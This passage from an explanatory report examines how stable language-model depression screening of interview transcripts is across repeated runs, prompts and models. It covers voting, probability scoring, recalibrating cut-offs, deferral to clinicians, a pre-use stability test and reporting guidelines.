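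Disagreement about a patient can come from an ambiguous transcript or from a prompt that makes the model unstable. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) supports the first explanation for many texts. Its 13 models agreed with a person's label about 89% of the time when two other people had agreed on the text, but 66% of the time when those two had disagreed. The models also disagreed more with each other on the texts that divided people. But labels can also conflict at a fixed cut-off because some configurations score everyone too high, as happened with Lin's lowest-scoring participants.

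Running several prompts on several patients' transcripts can separate the two causes. In this invented example, each cell gives the number of positive labels in five runs.

| Patient | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| X | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Patient X gets mixed labels from every prompt, so a clinician should look for ambiguity in the transcript. Prompt C gives mixed labels to every patient, including three whose labels never change under the other prompts, so the clinic should suspect that the prompt is causing the variation. If patient Z is depressed but never mentioned it in the interview, prompts A and B are wrong in all ten runs, and only evidence from outside the transcript could reveal the error.

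## Ways to reduce and report instability

A clinic can reduce flips in several ways, each of which addresses a different cause. Voting and probability-based scoring reduce variation from random sampling, averaging over prompts and models makes the result depend less on any one of them, and changing the cut-off compensates for scores that are too high or too low overall.

### Voting over repeated runs

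The simplest remedy is to run the prompt several times and keep the most common label. If a single run is positive with probability p, the majority of m runs is positive with probability

P = Σ C(m, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above m/2

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of m. Two such majorities disagree with probability 2P(1 − P).

| Chance that a single run is positive | Two single runs disagree | Two majorities of 5 disagree | Two majorities of 25 disagree |
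|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| 75% | 38% | 19% | 1% |
| 60% | 48% | 43% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Taking a majority vote across runs helps most when the runs already mostly agree. If only 60% of runs give the same answer, voting over five runs makes little difference, and each vote needs about 100 runs to bring disagreement between repeated votes down to 4%.

Voting also stabilises wrong labels. If a prompt's wording leads the model to flag someone who isn't depressed in 80% of runs, a majority vote over five runs is wrong 94% of the time. Voting can also make two prompts disagree more often, because it removes randomness that partly hides the effect of wording in single runs. If a transcript screens positive in 60% of runs under one wording and 40% under another, the two wordings disagree 52% of the time with single runs, 57% with majorities of five, and 74%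 with majorities of 25.

Deterministic inference makes a label repeatable without extra runs, but that label may not be the one that most sampled runs would give.

Majority voting across repeated runs may do little for accuracy. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) repeated two tasks ten times on 100 samples each, using 32 configurations. The majority vote was more accurate than a single run in only six configurations on one task and eight on the other, and the average gain was below 0.3 percentage points. The team went back to single runs. Single runs are reasonable for measuring average accuracy, but voting would still make the label more repeatable for a patient whose result changes between runs.

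Five runs cost about five times as much as one, though they needn't take longer. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a voting system for medical billing codes that runs all the copies at the same time and breaks ties by choosing the lowest value. In a screening program that coded negative as 0 and positive as 1, the same rule would turn every tie into a negative screen, though an odd number of runs avoids ties.

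With numerical scores, a clinic can average the runs instead. If r is the single-run ICC, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the ICC of an average of m runs as

mr / [1 + (m − 1)r]

In the study by Loweimi and colleagues, Llama's single-run ICC for anxiety on the worst automatic transcripts was 0.358. Averaging three runs would raise it to 0.63 and ten runs to 0.85, but reaching 0.90 would take 17. Phi-4 reached about 0.90 with a single run, so switching models would require far fewer runs than averaging Llama's scores.

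### Scores from probabilities

When a model answers without reasoning first, software can use the answer probabilities directly instead of sampling an answer, as Lin's expected-value score does. In the earlier PHQ-8 example, two sampled runs at a temperature of 1 disagreed 23% of the time, while the expected total was always 12.4, apart from rounding differences.

Moon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DepressLLM*, use the probabilities differently. Their model predicts a total score on the PHQ-9, from 0 to 27, and the software adds up the probabilities of all totals at or above the cut-off. With p(s) as the probability of total s,

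P(positive) = Σ p(s), summed over every s at or above the cut-off

confidence = 2 × |P(positive) − 0.5|

The person screens positive if P(positive) is above 0.5. This is the label that a majority of very many runs at a temperature of 1 would give, but it takes only one run. The confidence score also shows how often two sampled runs would disagree:

disagreement = (1 − confidence²) / 2

At a confidence of 0.95, two runs would disagree about 5% of the time, and at 0.5 about 38% of the time.

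The two methods can give different labels. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to a total of 8 and a 40% probability to a total of 16, and the cut-off is 10. The person screens positive by the expected total, which is 11.2, but negative by the summed probability of a positive screen, which is 40%. A clinic therefore needs to choose its method before looking at the results.

Some models generate a two-digit total such as "12" as a "1" followed by a "2", so the software has to multiply the probability of "1" by the probability that "2" comes next. It should count a total of 1 only if no other digit follows. Lin's code left out this check for some totals, but adding it changed none of the labels in a test sample.

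Moon and colleagues fine-tuned models on transcripts in which people described a happy memory and a distressing one, then tested them on 740 other people. With GPT-4.1, summing probabilities gave an AUC of 0.835 at a cut-off of 10, compared with 0.807 for reading the probabilities of a yes-or-no answer. At a cut-off of 5, the AUCs were 0.789 and 0.774. The paper's text reports a larger gain of 0.050, which doesn't match its results table. The team did not count how often labels flipped.

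These methods don't remove the effects of wording, format or model. Lin used no random draws, and two configurations picked at random still disagreed on 44% of participants. The methods also require access to the model's probabilities, and they can't capture the variation that arises when a model reasons before answering.

### Averaging over prompts and models

Averaging over different prompts and models can reduce differences that repeated runs do not. Lin projected that the dependability of depression scores would rise from 0.11 with one configuration to 0.55 with 11 models, five wordings and three formats.

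Averaging scores across models leaves some of the error because most of the models over-rate. The median offsets of Lin's 11 models average about +3.9 points, so averaging all their scores would make the error more consistent but still leave the result roughly four points too high.

In other tasks, most of the benefit came from the first few models and prompts. Messing projected that, compared with a single judge and prompt, three judging models and three prompts would cut the standard error of an average safety score by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and eight runs with the same three judges would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the single-judge, single-prompt cost.

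Those figures describe an average over many chatbot responses, whereas a clinic needs a label for each patient. Messing also had models predict which of two chatbot answers a person had preferred, a task closer to an individual decision. When the models rated each answer from 1 to 5, averaging over three models and five prompts raised agreement with the person's choice from 67.0% to 72.5%. When the models compared the answers directly, agreement rose only from 68.3% to 69.6%, with 15 times as many requests.

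In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, a majority vote across models also increased agreement with human labels, raising Krippendorff's alpha by an average of 0.07. The paper warns that this doesn't necessarily make the labels more accurate, because a majority can override a reasonable minority reading.

### One symptom at a time

Splitting an assessment into smaller questions can improve accuracy, but there is little evidence that it makes labels more stable. Lee, Han and Woo (2026), in *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, had a model answer 23 questions about each DAIC-WOZ interview on a scale of 0 to 10. Eight covered the PHQ-8 symptoms, and the rest covered language and distorted thinking. A linear regression fitted to 140 participants turned the answers into a PHQ-8 score.

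| Method | Average error, 46 DAIC-WOZ interviews | Average error, 86 E-DAIC interviews |
|---|---|---|
| 23 questions, near-zero temperature | 2.91 | 2.86 |
| 23 questions, ten runs at a temperature of 0.7 | 2.85 to 3.45 | 2.98 to 3.59 |
| 23 questions, reworded prompt | 3.22 | 3.31 |
| Direct request for a severity score | 3.51 | 3.87 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to random sampling and rewording. Its average error stayed below that of the direct request, but an average error can remain steady while individual scores move in opposite directions. They also did not repeat or reword the direct request, so the results can't show which method is more stable.

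*Dep-LLM* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has a model separately assess family, work, mental state, medical history and the overall picture. For each theme, the model rates how likely the person is to be depressed, healthy or neutral and explains why. *Dep-LLM* then combines the ratings, giving more weight to explanations whose tokens the model generated with less uncertainty.

With Gemma 3 12B, the full method of Lyu and colleagues raised accuracy on DAIC-WOZ from the direct prompt's 70.2% to 85.1%, but a simple majority vote over the themes left it at 70.2%. The reported scores imply a test set of 47 people, 14 with depression. The direct prompt found 11 of the 14 and wrongly flagged 11 others, while the full method found 10 and wrongly flagged three, so its advantage came entirely from fewer false alarms. Lyu and colleagues report no repeated runs that would show whether the same people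 get the same labels each time.

### Resetting the cut-off

Most of the disagreement between Lin's configurations arose because they flagged different numbers of people, which a clinic can correct with questionnaires from some of its own patients. Lin tested this by randomly choosing 40 participants and using their PHQ-8 results to select configurations with an AUC of at least 0.70. The same 40 results then set each configuration's cut-off by one of five rules:

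- subtract the average over-rating from every score and keep the cut-off at 10
- use linear regression to convert the model's scores into PHQ-8 scores
- use logistic regression to estimate the probability of a positive questionnaire, and flag people above 50%
- flag the same share of the 40 as had positive questionnaires
- choose the highest cut-off that still flags at least 80% of those with positive questionnaires

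Lin repeated the process 200 times and measured the results on the participants not among the 40. Figures in brackets are from the new interviews.

| Rule | Pairwise disagreement | Accuracy | Median sensitivity | Median specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cut-off of 10 | 40% (40%) | 61% (59%) | 83% (91%) | 67% (53%) |
| Subtract over-rating | 18% (21%) | 75% (74%) | 39% (49%) | 92% (92%) |
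| Linear regression | 16% (20%) | 75% (75%) | 42% (54%) | 91% (89%) |
| Logistic regression | 17% (20%) | 75% (75%) | 45% (56%) | 89% (87%) |
| Match the share flagged | 20% (21%) | 75% (75%) | 56% (62%) | 84% (84%) |
| Keep 80% of positives | 27% (27%) | 68% (69%) | 78% (79%) | 68% (70%) |

Matching the share of people flagged cut disagreement from 40% to 20% and raised accuracy from 61% to 75%. But sensitivity fell from 83% to 56%, and labelling everyone negative would have been about 70% accurate. A clinic that chose its rule by accuracy or agreement alone could miss more than half of the people who screened positive on the questionnaire.

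Subtracting the average over-rating misses so many participants because the models' scores vary much less than the questionnaire scores. It lowers a configuration's average to the participants' own average of 6.7 and leaves few scores above 10. Linear regression has a similar effect.

Flagging fewer people also lowers disagreement automatically. A rough calculation from median sensitivity and specificity gives a kappa of about 0.5 for both the linear rule and the matching rule, so the linear rule's lower disagreement doesn't mean it flags the same people more reliably.

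After matching the share flagged, increasing the number of questionnaires from 20 to 80 reduced disagreement only from 22% to 20%. A new cut-off changes how many people a configuration flags but not the order in which it ranks them. A clinic where one in ten patients is positive would still need more questionnaires to set a cut-off based on positive cases, because 40 of its patients would include only about four with positive questionnaires, compared with about 12 among 40 DAIC-WOZ participants.

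Some configurations still flagged very different shares of people after recalibration. A more flexible method, also using 40 questionnaires, reduced the gap between the configurations that flagged the most and the fewest people from 100 percentage points to 58, and to 65 in the new interviews. This fell short of Lin's prediction that the method would at least halve the gap.

A cut-off may also work worse in a new setting. Lin applied corrections from the original interviews unchanged to new ones, which used an automated interviewer and automatic transcripts. Subtracting the old offsets reduced the median share of interviewees flagged from 51% to 23%, below the 34% who had positive questionnaires. Cut-offs that matched the share flagged did better, flagging 37% with a median sensitivity of 72%. Both sets of interviews came from the same laboratory, so moving to a different clinic could cause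 larger errors.

### Sending contested cases to a clinician

A clinic can have the software label only the people on whom several configurations agree and send the rest to a clinician. Lin tested this after using the matching rule to reset the cut-offs. Coverage is the share of people the software labels.

| Method | Coverage | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One configuration labels everyone | 100% (100%) | 75% (75%) | 55% (61%) |
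| Majority labels everyone | 100% (100%) | 78% (80%) | 58% (65%) |
| Majority, if at least 80% agree | 71% (70%) | 86% (89%) | 56% (70%) |
| One configuration, same people as in the row above | 71% (70%) | 83% (84%) | 54% (66%) |
| One configuration, leaving out its own closest calls | 71% (70%) | 82% (82%) | 48% (57%) |
| Majority, if at least 90% agree | 56% (53%) | 90% (92%) | 55% (65%) |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from leaving out difficult cases. On the people who remained, a single configuration was 83% accurate, compared with 86% for the majority vote.

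The 80% rule deferred 21 of 45 people with positive questionnaires (47%) but 22 of 104 with negative ones (21%). This can be useful, since about half of the people sent to the clinician had positive questionnaires, but it could do harm if deferred patients wait longer for help than those who screen positive.

Lin did not calculate how much clinician time deferral would take, but the table allows a rough comparison with lowering the cut-off. This comparison assumes that the clinician assesses everyone who is deferred or flagged and correctly identifies those among them with a positive questionnaire. Under the 80% rule, the clinician would see about 60 of the 149 people and find about 34 of the 45 positives. With one configuration and the cut-off that keeps 80% of positives, the clinician would see about 68 and find about 35. Deferral saves some assessments here, but Lin's version ran hundreds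 of configurations on each interview.

Requiring every configuration to agree on a label would defer almost everyone. Before recalibration, ten randomly chosen configurations with an AUC of at least 0.70 gave conflicting labels to 94% of participants.

High accuracy on unanimous cases can also be misleading when most of them have the same correct label. In *AR-Med* (2025), six models judged the relevance of medical search results. They all agreed on 82.8% of the results, and their label differed from the human label on only 1.16% of those. But nearly 98% of the unanimous results were highly relevant, so a program that labeled everything highly relevant would have done about as well on them. The overall disagreement rate of 7.56% implies that the models' vote differed from the human label on about 38% of the remaining results.

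A clinic can also defer cases in which a single model's confidence is low. At a cut-off of 5, DepressLLM was 72.8% accurate across all 740 people. Accuracy was 80.0% among the 67.7% of people whose predictions had a confidence of at least 0.5, and 92.9% among the 11.5% whose predictions had a confidence of at least 0.95.

A clinician would never see the model's confident mistakes under this method. Two psychiatrists reviewed 16 cases in which a version of DepressLLM made a high-confidence prediction that conflicted with the person's questionnaire, and both agreed with the prediction in 12. However, they were assessing the model's predictions and explanations, which may have influenced them. They also criticised the model for treating past hardship as evidence of current depression and for giving overly confident predictions when a transcript contained little information.

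### A test before use

A clinic can measure stability on its own patients before relying on a configuration. The sizes below are suggestions rather than an established standard.

| Part of the test | What to do | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Use 100 local interviews with questionnaires, none of which helped set the cut-off | Share with positive questionnaires |
| Repeated runs | Run every prompt three times | Flip rate and the number of flips in each direction |
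| Paraphrases | Use five wordings that a clinician has checked for changes in meaning or assessment policy | Disagreement between wordings, minus disagreement between runs of the same wording |
| Answer format | Reverse the answer letters, if the prompt uses them | Share of labels that change |
| Transcription | Compare typed and automatic transcripts of the same interviews | Share of labels that change |
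| Accuracy | Compare the labels with the questionnaires | Sensitivity and specificity at the chosen cut-off |

Running five wordings three times each produces 15 labels per person, or 1,500 for 100 people. If the model rates each of the eight PHQ-8 symptoms separately, that takes 12,000 requests. Most of the prompt is the transcript, which is the same in every request for a given person, so caching could reduce the cost. However, the clinic should use caching in the test only if it will also use it in practice.

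The number of people limits how precise the result can be. If five of 100 people flip between two runs, the 95% confidence interval for the flip rate is about 2% to 11%. Even with no flips, the true rate could be 3% or 4%. To calculate intervals for the other measures, the clinic can repeatedly resample the 100 people with replacement, keeping each person's 15 labels together. Treating the labels as 1,500 independent observations would make the intervals too narrow. Messing also warns that intervals based only on reruns are a lower bound on the uncertainty, because they leave out the effects of other prompts and models.

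*An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (2026) reports stability in a similar way for software issue reports. The team ran each combination of model and prompt three times on 428 reports, then gave the share with three matching labels and Fleiss' kappa with a confidence interval. They also used Cochran's Q, which tests whether some runs are correct more often than others, and McNemar's test, which compares two prompts. If b cases are correct only under one prompt and c only under the other, McNemar's statistic is

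(b − c)² / (b + c)

If ten people are correctly classified only under the first prompt and ten only under the second, McNemar's statistic is zero, although 20 labels differ. A non-significant result therefore can't replace the flip rate.

### Updates and repeat visits

Lin recommends freezing the whole configuration after testing it, and treating it as a new instrument after any change to the model, numerical precision, software, transcription or wording. Before an update, while the old version is still available, a clinic can run both versions on the same stored transcripts, count how many results change in each direction and reset the cut-off if necessary.

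Stored transcripts also help clinics interpret score changes after a model update. In the earlier example, a patient's score fell from 12 to 8 after the model changed. The clinic can run the first transcript through the new model. If the score is also 8, the apparent improvement probably came from the update. If it is 12, the update is a less likely explanation, although the two interviews may still have covered different symptoms.

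### Reporting rules

TRIPOD-LLM is a reporting guideline for medical studies that use language models, with 19 main items and 50 sub-items. It calls for authors to report the model's name and version, the date its training ended, and the settings used to generate text, such as temperature and seed. They should also describe how they developed their prompts, including how consistent the outputs were. The consistency item doesn't specify a number of runs or a statistic, so a study could meet it without reporting how many people's labels changed.

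The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance also covers repeatability and reproducibility, but the agency's guidance documents are nonbinding recommendations. Neither the draft nor TRIPOD-LLM sets a maximum flip rate.

Many medical studies have not repeated their prompts. *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field* found that 63 of 89 studies (70.8%) did not repeat their measurements, and only five repeated them five times. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* describes the methods and reporting of radiology studies as inconsistent and highly variable, and attributes this to a lack of standardized guidelines.
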